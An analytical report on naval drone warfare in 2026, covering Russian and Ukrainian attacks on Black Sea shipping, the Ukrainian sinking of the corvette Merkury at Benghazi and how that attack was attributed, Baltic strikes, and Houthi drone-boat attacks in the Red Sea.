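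Naval drones certainly carried out the attack between those two. On 16 July the SBU and the Ukrainian navy hit the Panamanian-flagged Louise 1 and the Liberian-flagged Banda. The maritime security firm Ambrey said that two surface drones had struck a ship matching the Louise 1 near Tuapse, and that this departed from Ukraine's earlier practice of attacking only tankers under international sanctions. The Louise 1 was under Ukrainian sanctions alone.

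At about the same time, Russian missiles hit the grain ship Golden Leo and killed ten people. Korshak (2026), in *Black Sea Naval War Hots Up as Russia, Ukraine Trade Fiery Attacks*, says this was probably the war's deadliest attack on a merchant ship. He also writes that both sides had mostly left civilian ships alone until that weekend. This understates both sides' attacks in 2025 and June 2026, but he is right that the scale had changed.

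### Odesa empties, and so do Russia's ports

In late July many shipowners stopped sending ships to the Odesa region after Russian strikes on dozens of vessels. According to Euromaidan Press' *Reuters: Russia dismisses Black Sea ceasefire idea after Ukraine's offer*, three deepwater ports there handle more than 90% of Ukraine's farm exports, and the wheat harvest was at its peak. MarineLink's *Ukraine Offers Russia Truce in Black Sea* (2026) reports that Ukrainian grain exports in the first part of August were 76% lower than a year earlier. Railways and the Danube could replace only a small part of the lost shipments.

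Russia gave up enforcing a blockade with warships in 2023, but in 2026 it came close to imposing one with aerial drones and missiles. It could do this without stopping every ship, by convincing shipowners and insurers that the next one might be hit. Russia does not appear to have made much use of naval drones.

Russian trade suffered in the same way. S&P Global's *Escalating ship attacks at Russian Black Sea ports stall wheat trade* (2026) reports that drones hit five grain ships near Novorossiysk and Tuapse in one week in August, but does not specify the type of drone. It adds that grain shipments from the Azov ports, roughly a quarter of Russia's total, had stopped in July. Russian wheat exports in September were 52% lower than a year earlier, and by late October Ukraine was exporting half the farm goods it had planned. Grain prices hardly moved because world wheat stocks were high.

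The Financial Times found that war-risk insurance had reached up to 15% of a ship's hull value, nearly twice the rate in the Persian Gulf. Owners who kept sailing turned to older ships, which cost less to insure, and to crews from Syria, Egypt and Azerbaijan. Syrian sailors earned about $800 a month, with double pay for days in the combat zone and a promise of $25,000 to $50,000 to their families if they died.

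### The war reaches Romanian waters

Since 2023, ships bound for Ukraine had sheltered by staying close to the coasts of Romania and Bulgaria, but in October 2026 this stopped working. *Drones attack at least seven cargo vessels in Black Sea* (Heath, 2026) reports two people dead and 25 missing after attacks off the two countries. On 13 October, drones hit the Ukrainian cargo ship Chelsea 3 off Bulgaria. *Ukraine War Turns Black Sea Into World’s Deadliest Shipping Lane* (The Moscow Times, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal figures that drones had struck eight merchant ships in Romanian or Bulgarian territorial waters, or the zones next to them, by the end of the month. They hit two more further out in Bulgaria's exclusive economic zone. A drone struck another ship at the Ukrainian port of Izmail on the Danube after it had sailed along both coasts.

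The Moscow Times does not say whether these drones were aerial or naval. They were probably aerial, since Russia has many more aerial than naval drones with the necessary range, but this is an inference. Sources agree more about who sent them. *Russian drone attacks turn the Black Sea into the world’s deadliest waterway* (Lister and Kourdi, 2026) attributes at least a dozen recent hits on merchant ships to Russia, and Ambrey estimated in October that Russia had carried out about 90% of strikes on commercial vessels over the previous 45 days. Ukraine also continued its attacks. On 6 October, according to Russian media, naval drones hit the tanker Aframax Rio off Sochi and left burning oil on the water.

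From 13 to 15 November, Russia attacked Ukraine-bound ships inside Romania's territorial waters. *Rocking the boat* (2026), by the Warsaw think tank OSW, calls these Russia's first large-scale attacks on such ships there and treats them as a further stage in an escalation that began in July and involved both Russia and Ukraine. Its summary does not name the weapons. Territorial waters extend up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the shore and belong to the coastal state, so this was a clear case of horizontal escalation, and Ryzhenko's forecast had proved wrong in less than a year. Insurers had also misjudged the risk. In late October they still left Romanian, Bulgarian and Turkish territorial waters out of their highest risk category.

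The three NATO members on the Black Sea had limited means to respond. Since 2024 they have run a joint mine-clearing group, which deals with drifting mines and was not designed to protect convoys from drones. NATO's Eastern Sentry operation, launched in September 2025, concentrates on deterrence and protecting infrastructure. Türkiye's closure of its straits to warships prevents the war from growing but also keeps out allied ships that could escort freighters.

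Romania had been slow to blame anyone for the fire aboard the Yara J in October. NATO's founding treaty promises collective defence if someone attacks a member's territory. The allies decide whether a strike on a passing foreign freighter counts as such an attack, and a government that wants to avoid war with Russia has good reason not to raise the question. Türkiye focused mainly on diplomacy and proposed truces to both sides.

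### Why the counts differ

Published totals for 2026 range from a few dozen attacks to several hundred ships. Bloomberg's *Turkey and UN Broker New Talks on Russia-Ukraine Black Sea Truce* and USM's *In 2026, Russia attacked merchant vessel more than 70 times* (2026) each report a total from the Ukrainian government. Kuehne+Nagel (2026), a logistics company, repeats a Turkish seafarers' union's total but warns that such claims are hard to check because the conflict is so opaque. The National, a newspaper in Abu Dhabi, published its own total in November.

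| Who counted | Period in 2026 | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Brovdi (Pruchnicka) | One night in mid-July | 20 Russian vessels |
| Robert Brovdi (Meduza) | 11 weeks, as of September | More than 300 Russian vessels |
| Turkish seafarers' union (Kuehne+Nagel) | July | More than 35 commercial ships |
| Ukraine's infrastructure ministry (Bloomberg) | July to mid-August | 52 civilian ships, Russian attacks only |
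| Oleksiy Kuleba, Ukrainian minister (USM) | Year to date | More than 70 Russian attacks on merchant ships |
| The National | January to June | 11 attacks |
| The National | July to November | 54 attacks |
| Ambrey and the International Maritime Organization (Meduza) | January to late October | More than 570 ships |
| Ambrey (The Moscow Times) | January to early November | More than 300 attacks |

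Some of these figures barely overlap, because Brovdi counts ships hit by Ukrainian drones, while the ministry's and Kuleba's figures cover only Russian attacks. Some figures also count attacks and others count ships. One attack can hit several ships, which may explain why both 300 attacks and 570 ships are attributed to Ambrey. The National's total of 54 is the hardest to reconcile with the others, since the Ukrainian ministry had already counted 52 by mid-August. The newspaper probably left out most of Brovdi's claims, which rest largely on his own announcements. The number of hits is also a poor measure of harm, since the Yasa Polaris, which had no visible damage, counts the same as the Golden Leo. The National's figures still show attacks rising about fivefold from the first half of the year to the months after it.

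Deaths are only slightly easier to establish. The Financial Times counted at least 40 dead seafarers by late October, and The Wall Street Journal counted more than 30 dead and more than 20 missing in November. The counts may differ because the newspapers treated the missing differently. Both death counts exceed the toll in the Gulf, where about 130 attacks in the war between the United States and Iran had killed 25 seafarers.

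### The truce offers and the Kerch bridge

On 9 August, Türkiye called for a moratorium on attacks in the Black Sea. Within days Ukraine had sent Russia an offer, through a third party, to stop attacks on civilian targets there. By then the war was disrupting ports on both sides. Odesa was nearly idle, and Ukraine's strike on the naval base at Novorossiysk on 12 August led all three grain terminals in the port to suspend work for two days.

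Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, said on 14 August that Moscow had received no formal proposal. According to Meduza's *Russia won't accept a new Black Sea truce* (2026), Russia also objected that the West had already broken its word once, apparently over the 2022 grain deal. A week later, Volodymyr Zelenskyy gave another explanation, saying that Russia would spare grain ships only if Ukraine stopped attacking the Russian energy industry (Bloomberg, *Zelenskyy Says Putin Rejected Black Sea Shipping Truce Offer*, 2026).

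By October, Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, had said that Türkiye, India, Egypt and the United States had each proposed a ceasefire, and that Ukraine would accept one covering energy and the Black Sea, "but only in that combination". Hürriyet Daily News' *Russia rejects limited Black Sea truce* reports that Putin nonetheless turned down proposals to end strikes on refineries in return for an end to strikes on shipping. His spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, dismissed "piecemeal arrangements" and said Russia would keep trying to stop military supplies from reaching Ukraine by sea. Russia was evidently willing to accept a piecemeal arrangement when it suited it, though, because later that month it agreed to a local ceasefire so that civilians could leave the occupied town of Oleshky.

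Ukraine struck the Kerch bridge several times between 16 and 19 November. Drone boats had attacked it in 2023, but this time one of its arches collapsed after a final strike with Neptune and Flamingo missiles, according to Meduza's *Zelensky calls Crimea bridge strike an ‘unprecedented operation’* (2026). PBS News' *'The symbol of the occupation'* (2026) describes how Ukrainian forces had spent weeks wearing down the air defences. The strike also affected merchant shipping, as the fallen span blocked ships from leaving the Sea of Azov, according to *Ukrainian Strike Sends More Than 270 Meters of Russia’s Crimean Bridge* from UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet.

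On 19 November Putin said that he had discussed a ceasefire in several areas with his Security Council but dropped the idea because of the strikes on the Crimean Bridge. Meduza's *Putin: Russia refuses to negotiate ceasefire with Ukraine after strikes on Crimean Bridge* (2026) also quotes him as promising a "far more painful" response. Ukraine then proposed a narrower ceasefire covering only food exports by sea. Zakharova refused it on 2 December, citing Putin's words about the bridge, according to Kommersant's *Захарова отвергла предложение Украины о перемирии в Черном море* (2026).

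The bridge is a weak explanation for Russia's refusal, because Russia had already refused in August and October, for other reasons each time. Putin's account of the Security Council discussion may be true, and nobody outside it can check. But the large attacks in Romanian waters ended on 15 November, a day before the first strike on the bridge, so Russia was widening its campaign while it says it was considering a pause. In 2023 the Kremlin denied that an attack on the same bridge had anything to do with its leaving the grain deal. The Kremlin seems to link strikes on the bridge to its policy at sea when it finds the link useful.

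### What the drones changed

With almost no warships, Ukraine could hardly have fought this campaign without drones. The 2025 model of the Sea Baby has an advertised range of 1,500 kilometres, more than the length of the Black Sea. Aerial drones then let Ukraine attack in large numbers. If Brovdi's figure is roughly right, his forces hit almost four ships a day for 11 weeks, which limpet mines or a handful of missile boats could not have done. The low cost of each attempt fits the view that drones make attacks more frequent, and no attacker lost a sailor. Large numbers of cheap attacks also lead to mistakes, and the Financial Times reports that some of the ships were hit by accident.

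The SBU already had drone boats near a tanker off Novorossiysk in August 2023, but its mission chief told the operators to leave it alone. By November 2025 that decision had changed, the SBU had a better weapon, and the American government did not object. Later attacks on grain ships and on tankers not under international sanctions needed no new technology either.

Russia depended less on drones. From the first day of the war it had missiles that could reach ships in Odesa, and it used them on the Golden Leo. Drones made it cheaper for Russia to threaten every ship on the route. Russia had held back from attacking ships off Romania because of a political judgement about NATO, and it revised that judgement in the autumn of 2026 without any obvious change in its weapons.

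Both governments could therefore have stopped most of the attacks by ordering their forces not to launch drones, though the mines already adrift would have remained a threat. Such a truce would have been harder to keep, because nobody claimed the drone attacks on the Midvolga 2 and the Yasa Polaris, and either side could have declared the truce broken after another unclaimed attack.

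## The Benghazi sinking and the attribution of attacks at sea

Ukraine's campaign against Russian ships also reached far beyond the Black Sea. At dawn on 22 November 2026, drone boats hit the Russian corvette Merkury at its berth in Benghazi, in eastern Libya, and the ship burned, capsized and sank. President Zelenskyy confirmed the next morning that Ukrainian forces had carried out the attack. Outsiders had already identified Ukraine as the probable attacker, but several facts are still in dispute.

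The Merkury entered service in 2023, was about 105 metres long and had a crew of roughly 90. It belonged to the Black Sea Fleet but operated from Arctic bases, probably because Türkiye had closed its straits to warships. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian sea drones sink Russian warship in Libya, killing Russians and Libyans* (2026), it had spent several days in Benghazi to refuel and resupply under an agreement between Russia and the authorities there. The United Nations recognises Libya's Government of National Unity, based in Tripoli in the west. A rival administration governs the east, backed by Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army, which has close ties to Moscow.

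### From the explosion to the confirmation

Benghazi residents suspected drones from the start and said they had seen three attack the ship. The Insider's *Russian and Libyan nationals killed in drone attack on corvette Merkury* (2026) cites a Libyan government statement that an attack had probably caused the explosion.

Satellite images soon confirmed the loss. *Ukraine’s Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) includes one image of the Merkury intact on 21 November and others of it in flames and then on its side, with only the bow above water. The images did not show what had caused the fire, and an accident in the ship's ammunition magazine could have looked much the same from above.

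The best physical evidence was an unexploded drone boat that local people photographed. Sutton (2026), in *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified*, matched it the same day to the Sargan-3000 family of Ukrainian boats, which the SBU calls the Sea Baby II. The same type won the drone boat duel in September. Sutton judged the photograph credible and concluded that Ukrainian drone boats had "almost certainly" carried out the attack.

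Two Libyan National Army officers then anonymously blamed Ukraine, according to CBS News' *Russian warship struck by suspected Ukrainian sea drones at Benghazi naval base* (2026), and an anonymous Ukrainian source told Altman and Rogoway that the SBU had launched the boats. The SBU still said nothing. CNA's *UN urges probe after Russian ship attacked off Libya* (2026), published early on 23 November, reported that nobody had yet claimed responsibility.

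Zelenskyy claimed responsibility for the attack a few hours later. The Ukrainian authorities also released video showing several boats slamming into the side of the moored ship, according to *Ukraine confirms it sank Russian corvette in Libyan port* (Höller, 2026). A government can claim an attack that it did not carry out, but there is little reason to doubt this claim because it came with footage and matched evidence that others had already published.

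### What stayed in dispute

The most important dispute is over where the boats came from. The two Libyan officers said Ukrainian forces had launched them from a Ukrainian-run base in western Libya. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sinks Russian Corvette 1,000 Miles From Home in Stunning Seven-Drone Operation*, the SBU says a larger "mother ship" carried the boats to the area and launched them. Altman and Rogoway could not confirm either account.

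Both sides have motives to misrepresent what happened. The Libyan National Army gains if its rivals in Tripoli look complicit, while Ukraine has good reason to protect a host. The claim about a base predates the attack. In September, CNN quoted a Ukrainian navy drone operator who said his unit was using a military base in Misrata, in western Libya, to attack Russia's shadow fleet. Xinhua reported that the Libyan defence ministry denied having any arrangement that lets foreign forces attack others from Libyan territory. Misrata is more than 400 kilometres from Benghazi by sea, but Maguras had already made a longer trip in 2023, so range does not settle where the attack was launched. Both accounts could be partly true if the mother ship had sailed from a port in western Libya.

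The counts of the boats are easier to reconcile. Zelenskyy gave a total of seven for the attacks on both ships. The Libyan officers said their forces had destroyed at least four and two had hit the corvette, which leaves one for the cargo ship that Ukraine attacked the same evening. The three that residents saw could be the ones that got close. But this count may be wrong, because the Libyan side also reported a group of drones approaching that evening.

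Reports identified the cargo ship differently. Meduza reported that it flew the Maltese flag. Militarnyi's *Unknown Naval Drones Attack Cargo Ship in Libyan Waters* (2026) attributed the attack only to "unknown" drones, although footage already showed a helicopter chasing one of them. The Ukrainian outlet UNN then suggested that the ship might be the Ascalon, which belongs to a company under American sanctions and has carried military cargo from Russia to Syria. Altman and Rogoway also used that name. On 23 November the SBU called it the Angara, another ship under sanctions, which it said the Merkury regularly escorted. UNITED24 Media gave its IMO number, 9179842. Ships keep this number when their name, owner or flag changes, so the Angara is the best identification, although it comes from the attacker. The report of a Maltese flag remains unexplained.

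Reported casualties have risen over time. New Vision's *UN urges probe after Russian ship attacked off Libya* (2026) cites authorities as saying that rescuers had saved all the crew members, who had only minor injuries, but this may have referred only to the cargo ship. Höller cites Reuters, whose medical sources counted ten injured, including Russians and Libyans, and Al Jazeera, which reported one death. Two Libyan naval officers then died of their wounds, according to the Associated Press, as cited in Focus's *Удары по флоту РФ* (2026). Their deaths are the best established. The number of Russian sailors killed is much less certain, since Al Jazeera's sources said only that an unknown number had died.

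### Libyan, Russian and Ukrainian reactions

The eastern administration called the attack a violation of its sovereignty. Its prime minister, Osama Hammad, said that Libya was not a party to the war and asked Kyiv to explain what its military experts were doing in the country. According to Meduza, he also appealed to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, and his government began a joint investigation with Russia.

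Musa al-Kuni, deputy head of the Presidential Council in Tripoli, said the attack amounted to a declaration of war on Libya and raised the possibility of going to the International Court of Justice, according to Focus's *Нападение на российский корвет «Меркурий»* (2026). The foreign ministry was more careful. It denied any understanding with Ukraine and blamed the parties that brought foreign forces into the country, which in Benghazi means Haftar's side and Russia, according to Xinhua's *Libya's Tripoli-based gov't denies reports of understandings with Ukraine over Benghazi incidents* (2026). It added that the presence of those forces did not justify violating Libyan sovereignty. The denial matters legally as well as politically, because a neutral state must not let a belligerent use its territory for attacks.

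Russia said little about the strike. The Kremlin's spokesman declined to comment and referred reporters to the defence ministry, though the state outlet Vesti called the strike a terrorist attack in *Президентский совет Ливии потребовал экстренного заседания СБ ООН по Украине* (2026). Zelenskyy called it "an exemplary Ukrainian operation". The UN mission in Libya asked for an independent investigation and warned against escalation, according to allAfrica's *Libya* (2026).

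After the two officers died, the Libyan National Army promised on 24 or 25 November to respond at a time and place of its choosing. It has no obvious way to strike Ukraine. It could most easily reach the Ukrainians it says are in western Libya, but attacking them could restart fighting between the two halves of the country. That would be horizontal escalation in both senses, since it would add a new place and a new party. The sinking had already extended the war between Russia and Ukraine to a Libyan harbour.

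### From wreckage to operator to state

Investigators of an attack at sea usually work backwards from the damage to the weapon, its operator and finally the government behind it. Each step needs its own evidence, so an investigator can be nearly certain about one and know almost nothing about the next.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images from before and after | That a ship burned or sank, and roughly when | What caused the explosion |
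| Damage to the hull | Whether the blast came from outside, and how far below the waterline | Whether a drone, a diver or a torpedo delivered the charge |
| A recovered or photographed drone | Its type, and often its maker | Who launched it |
| Ship tracks, radar and navigation data | Where the drone or its mother ship started | Whether the government there knew |
| Control signals and communication accounts | Who steered the drone, and perhaps from where | Who gave the order |
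| Anonymous officials | Details that nobody has published | Anything their own side has a motive to invent |
| A public claim with footage | That the claimant very probably carried out the attack | Details the claimant wants to hide, such as the launch site |

Sutton's identification shows the limits of physical evidence. One of the photographs he used for comparison shows the same type of boat on display at an arms show, and another shows one that washed up in Romania. A buyer, or somebody who found such a boat, could in principle use it to attack a ship and let Ukraine take the blame. In Benghazi this was far-fetched, because Ukraine was at war with the ship's owner and had used these boats before. Attributing the attack to Ukraine therefore depended on motive and past behaviour as well as the type of boat. Motive and past behaviour would help much less if the target had several enemies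 with access to the same boats.

Identifying the state that supplied a weapon does not identify the state that used it. UN investigators, for example, have used components to trace Houthi weapons to Iran, but this does not show that Iran ordered any particular attack.

The anonymous Libyan officers had reason to exaggerate how many boats they had stopped, so their admission that two got through is more credible than their account of the launch site. Ukraine's account is reliable on who attacked, because Ukraine accepted the blame, but much less reliable on who may have helped.

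### Explosions that nobody claimed

The evidence was much thinner in several earlier cases. In December 2024 the Russian cargo ship Ursa Major sank between Spain and Algeria. Russia's foreign ministry reported an explosion in the engine room, while the owner, a defence ministry contractor, said three blasts had holed the ship's side and called the sinking terrorism. The Spanish newspaper La Verdad later reported that investigators were considering a torpedo. In February 2025 explosions damaged the tanker Seajewel at a terminal near Savona in Italy. Prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation, and limpet mines were the suspected cause. In June 2025 an explosion off Libya flooded the engine room of another tanker, the Vilamoura, which tugs towed to Greece.

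Ambrey, a maritime security firm, told Altman and Rogoway that the Benghazi strikes followed a series of "attacks and unexplained explosions" involving the Ursa Major, the Seajewel, the Vilamoura and the Arctic Metagaz, a gas tanker hit by drone boats in March 2026. Altman and Rogoway describe an established pattern of Ukraine attacking Russia-linked ships in the Mediterranean. This is well supported for some attacks, such as the one on the empty tanker Qendil. In December 2025, an SBU source told them that Ukrainian aerial drones had hit it more than 2,000 kilometres from Ukraine. But using the pattern to explain the explosions on the Ursa Major, the Seajewel and the Vilamoura is partly circular, because those ships make up much of the early pattern. Later attacks make Ukrainian involvement in these three cases more plausible, but they don't show how the explosions happened.

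No public evidence shows that a naval drone hit any of the three. Underwater drones and limpet mines both explode against the hull below the waterline, and the holes may look similar. Debris such as a motor, a battery or part of a guidance system would distinguish them, but any from the Ursa Major would be lying in deep water. A limpet mine can also have a timer, so a diver may have attached it in a port that the ship left days earlier. That gives investigators many more places and people to consider than they had in Benghazi, where residents watched the boats arrive.

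Limpet mines are at least as deniable as drone boats, and navies have used them since the Second World War. An underwater drone could attack a ship under way with the same deniability and without putting a diver at risk. The SBU publicly claimed to have used one against a submarine in Novorossiysk in December 2025. If an attacker used a drone against a ship in the same way but kept quiet, records might list the attack only as another unexplained explosion.

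### The Baltic attacks of November 2026

In November two attacks took place in the Gulf of Finland, the narrow eastern arm of the Baltic Sea. On 11 November the SBU attacked the Russian corvette Naro-Fominsk in Russian waters, during a large aerial drone raid on the oil port of Ust-Luga. The Maritime Executive's *Huge Drone Raid on Ust-Luga Covered an Attack on Russian Corvette* (2026) argues that the raid kept Russian air defences busy. Estonian defence sources saw smoke from the ship as it withdrew towards St Petersburg. The corvette can carry cruise missiles able to reach Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an ordinary military reason to attack it.

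Ten days later a drone set fire to the Sparta II, a cargo ship that had once moved Russian military equipment out of Syria. According to Meduza, the attack took place in international waters, and the burning ship then drifted into Finland's territorial waters. Finnish, Estonian and Russian rescuers helped fight the fire, and the ship was back in Russian waters by 23 November. Euronews' *UN urges probe after Russian ship attacked by drones off Libya* (2026) reports that Finland's border guard called the strike Ukrainian. These reports do not specify whether the drones in either attack were aerial or naval.

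Finland's statement is unusually good evidence about who was responsible. Finland supports Ukraine against Russia, so it had little reason to wrongly blame Ukraine and some reason to stay silent. It also monitors those waters with its own ships and radars, whereas a distant government would have to rely on information from the two belligerents.

The Baltic attacks also test whether inadvertent escalation explains such incidents. Escalation is inadvertent only when the attacker does not know that the other side would see the attack as escalatory. Finland had already warned Ukraine not to attack ships in the Gulf, a busy channel with important power and data cables on its seabed. If Ukraine attacked the Sparta II after that, it knew that a friendly government objected, so any trouble between the two countries over the ship would not be inadvertent. Ukraine apparently judged that Finland's anger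 would do it little harm.

### Baker's argument about the gray zone

Baker argues that naval drones tempt states into repeated, deniable attacks until one of them misjudges what its rival will tolerate. Her argument depends heavily on the difficulty of attributing attacks. Ships and coastal authorities largely rely on vessels to identify themselves, so a drone that stays silent or broadcasts a false identity can hide its origin. In past cases, she writes, governments have done nothing only because they lacked conclusive proof, and the suspected state could plausibly deny responsibility.

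Proxies make attribution harder, because a state can have somebody else operate a drone, and the link between them is very hard to prove. Baker cites research by Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues on gray-zone crises, which found that non-state proxies use violence more often than states do and tend to provoke more aggressive responses.

The Benghazi sinking fits only part of this argument. Using a drone boat hid Ukraine's role for less than two days, and Ukraine apparently did not want to hide it. The disabled boat gave investigators more evidence than a missile would have, since missiles leave mostly fragments. Ukraine had also claimed its attacks on the Kairos and the Virat within hours. This does not refute Baker, who limits her argument to hostile acts short of war. A state already at war has less to lose by claiming an attack and can gain prestige by doing so.

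Her argument works better for Libya, which was not at war with Ukraine. The uncertainty there is now about whether the government in Tripoli let Ukraine use a base, rather than about who carried out the attack, and the denial remains plausible. Baker's concern about misjudgment also has some support, since the Libyan National Army threatened retaliation over two deaths that Ukraine may not have intended, though nobody has yet acted on the threat.

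The attacks that investigators can attribute are also a biased sample. If a state used an underwater drone and kept quiet, the explosion would probably be recorded as having no known cause. The public record therefore cannot show how often drones have helped attackers stay hidden. It does show that surface drone boats are poor at concealing an attacker's identity when witnesses are nearby. In the three Mediterranean cases, the attackers, if there were any, stayed hidden, but they may not have used drones.

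### Whether autonomy would leave less evidence

An adversary can detect the signal between a remotely controlled boat and its operator, and perhaps locate one of them. If the boat uses a commercial satellite service, as Ukraine's first boats did with Starlink, the company may know which account was active and where. Baker notes that liability for an uncrewed vessel depends partly on whether investigators can trace its commands to an operator, and that responsibility may extend to a company or even the designers. A fully autonomous boat needs no link to an operator after launch, so it would leave little of this evidence.

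A fully autonomous boat would leave different evidence because it has to carry its instructions on board. These might include the boundaries of the area where it may attack, a profile of the ship it is looking for, and the waypoints of its route, perhaps back to the launch site. A remotely controlled boat can do without most of this because an operator supplies it during the mission. If a fully autonomous boat had been recovered at Benghazi, its memory might have settled the dispute over the launch site.

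Stored data could also help show what the attacker intended. Suppose an autonomous boat hit a neutral freighter. If its target profile described a Russian corvette, the attack was probably a mistake, and the victim's government would have a reason to demand compensation instead of retaliating. If the profile described the freighter, someone had chosen it as the target. If an operator had steered the boat remotely, evidence of intent might exist only in the operator's memory or in a recording the attacker keeps.

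Investigators would often be unable to recover usable data. The charge on a one-way attack drone can destroy the memory, and the owner can encrypt the data or program the boat to erase it. Baker expects manufacturers to put less technology on board, partly so that others can steal or trace less of it. The data can also be false, because an attacker could load a route that starts in another country's port, and whoever recovers the boat could alter the files before publishing them. At Benghazi the eastern authorities are investigating jointly with Russia, so Ukraine could easily dismiss any data they published from the boat. The UN mission's call for an independent investigation would matter even more if the main evidence were digital.

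Autonomy would affect attribution less underwater, because a submerged drone usually has no control link to follow. A recovered vehicle and its data may already be the only way to trace the drone. On the surface, an autonomous boat that explodes as planned would leave less evidence than a remotely controlled one, but an autonomous boat that fails could leave much more. This is an inference from how the boats work, since none of these attacks is known to have involved a fully autonomous boat.

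## Houthi drone boats in the Red Sea

The Houthis rule Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and much of the country's north and west, including the Red Sea port of Hodeidah. Almost every state recognises a rival government in Aden, although Iran accepted a Houthi ambassador in 2019. On 19 November 2023, six weeks after the war in Gaza began, Houthi commandos landed by helicopter on the car carrier Galaxy Leader and captured the ship and its 25 crew. The group said it would attack ships linked to Israel, and later extended the threat to any ship whose owner traded with Israeli ports. Roughly 15% of world trade passes through the Suez Canal at the northern end of the Red Sea, so a group without a conventional navy could hurt economies far from Yemen.

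### A few boats among many missiles

The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen, in its *Final report* (2024), counted at least 134 attacks on merchant ships and on American and British warships between mid-November 2023 and the end of July 2024. Most involved missiles and aerial drones. Drone boats probably made up only a small share, since García García and colleagues counted at least 22 attacks by uncrewed vessels in 2024, including those in the Black Sea.

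The Houthis had used such boats before. In January 2017, three of them attacked a Saudi frigate off Hodeidah and killed two sailors. SpaceWar's *Yemen rebel 'suicide boat' attack kills Saudi sailors* (2017) reports that the Saudi-led coalition blamed suicide boats, while Houthi television attributed the attack to a guided missile. The American admiral commanding in the region later said the Houthis had steered the boat by remote control. The UN panel also describes the two types the Houthis paraded in September 2023 as remote-controlled craft carrying explosives.

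The first drone boat of the Red Sea campaign exploded on 4 January 2024 without hitting a ship. The first ship to sink, the Rubymar, had been hit by a missile.

### The Tutor

On 12 June 2024 a small white boat ran into the stern of the Tutor, a Greek-owned bulk carrier with 22 crew, about 120 kilometres south-west of Hodeidah. Houthi footage appears to show dummies in the boat, which would have made it look like a fishing craft. The explosion flooded the engine room and almost certainly killed a Filipino sailor there. UKMTO, a British naval centre that collects reports from merchant ships, recorded the second hit as an airborne projectile, but the footage appears to show another drone boat striking the ship's side.

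American forces had evacuated the other 21 people from the Tutor by 14 June. The ship drifted without a crew, and on 18 June UKMTO reported debris and oil at its last known position. The attack disabled the ship, which took about six days to sink.

A missile usually hits a ship high up and starts a fire, whereas a drone boat hits at the waterline and causes flooding. The flooding does not always sink the ship. Drone boats hit the Transworld Navigator and the Chios Lion in the following weeks, and both could still sail. The Houthis also used drone boats in the attack on the tanker Cordelia Moon in October 2024, according to the panel's *Final report* for 2025.

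### The Magic Seas

The next sinkings came in July 2025, after the Houthis had attacked no merchant ship for 230 days. On 6 July the Magic Seas was carrying fertiliser and steel from China to Türkiye. JMIC (2025), an information centre linked to a naval coalition, published a timed record of the attack:

- **11:25 UTC:** Four or five small craft attacked. The ship's armed guards exchanged fire with them, and a rocket-propelled grenade damaged the bridge. Most of the crew sheltered in a fortified room.
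- **12:48:** Seven or eight craft were attacking.
- **14:01:** The ship's security officer confirmed that a missile had hit the cargo hold. The guards had stopped two of four drone boats, and the other two had hit the ship.
- **15:41:** The crew abandoned ship, with the cargo hold on fire and the engine room flooding. A passing merchant vessel rescued all 22 people.

Riviera's *The scale and tactical nature of the Houthi attacks have changed* quotes the security firm Diaplous, which says the guards stopped the two boats about 100 metres away. Diaplous blames one of the other boats for the fire in the hold and says the last caused only limited flooding near the stern. The missile could also have started the fire, so it is uncertain how much of the damage the drone boats caused.

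According to Naval News' *Houthis sunk two merchant ships in Red Sea in a week*, Houthi fighters boarded the ship and sank it with explosives. They were able to board because the drone boats had helped drive off the crew.

### The Eternity C

The attack on the Eternity C began the next day. The ship was sailing empty to Saudi Arabia after delivering food aid to Somalia. JMIC recorded several small boats firing grenades at it from 16:34 UTC. It lost propulsion within an hour and a half and was listing by the next morning. It sank at 04:50 UTC on 9 July, according to EUNAVFOR ASPIDES (2025), the European Union's naval mission.

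The Houthis said they had sunk the Eternity C with an unmanned boat and six cruise and ballistic missiles, S&P Global reported. JMIC did not mention a drone boat in its record of the attack. Photographs show a hole near the engine room with its edges bent outwards, which suggests an explosion inside the ship. A missile that penetrated the hull or a charge placed by boarders could have caused this. The evidence that a drone boat sank the Eternity C is therefore much weaker than it is for the Tutor.

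The *Eternity C* had 25 people aboard. Human Rights Watch's *Houthi Video of False Confessions an Apparent War Crime* (2025) reports that at least four died. Rescuers picked up ten people, and the Houthis took the other survivors to Yemen, where they filmed captives repeating a false claim that the ship had been bound for Israel. The Maritime Executive's *Seafarers from Eternity C Return Home After Months in Houthi Captivity* (2025) reports that the Houthis released the captives through Oman on 3 December. The Houthis counted ten captives and Oman counted eleven, apparently because one was a security guard. Oman's count fits the number aboard, since ten rescued, eleven captured and four dead make 25.

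Human Rights Watch's *Yemen Houthis Attacks on Cargo Ships Apparent War Crimes* (2025) found that neither ship had any connection to Israel. JMIC, however, concluded that the Houthis chose both because they, or other ships with the same owners or managers, had visited Israeli ports. The Houthis were probably following their own announced criteria, but that does not make the ships lawful targets.

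### Escorts, air strikes and a partial truce

The United States organised naval escorts in December 2023, and the European Union followed in February 2024. On 9 January 2024 the Houthis launched 18 aerial drones and three missiles towards the shipping lanes. Two days later American and British forces began bombing Yemen. According to the UN panel, they had intercepted or destroyed more than 800 missiles, drones and drone boats by the end of July, though the panel could not verify how much this had weakened the Houthis.

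Israel began its own strikes in July 2024, after a Houthi aerial drone hit Tel Aviv. It bombed Hodeidah's port, the main entry point for humanitarian aid, and later destroyed aircraft at Sanaa's airport. Israel was mostly responding to missiles and aerial drones fired at its territory.

The largest campaign, Operation Rough Rider, began in March 2025. The panel's 2025 report puts the number of strikes at more than 1,000 in one place and more than 800 in another, while the Houthis counted 1,712. On 17 April American forces bombed the fuel port at Ras Isa. The New Arab's *Human Rights Watch calls for war crimes investigation into US strike* (2025) reports that the attack killed 84 civilians, about ten times the number of seafarers known to have died in Houthi attacks from November 2023 to July 2025.

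According to American estimates, the campaign greatly reduced missile and aerial drone launches. Military experts from several countries told the panel that its effect was limited, because the Houthis still knew how to build weapons and could pay for parts. Oman then brokered an understanding on 6 May 2025. The panel writes that the United States and Britain agreed to stop their attacks and the Houthis agreed to leave American and British ships alone. The understanding did not cover Israel or ships the Houthis linked to it.

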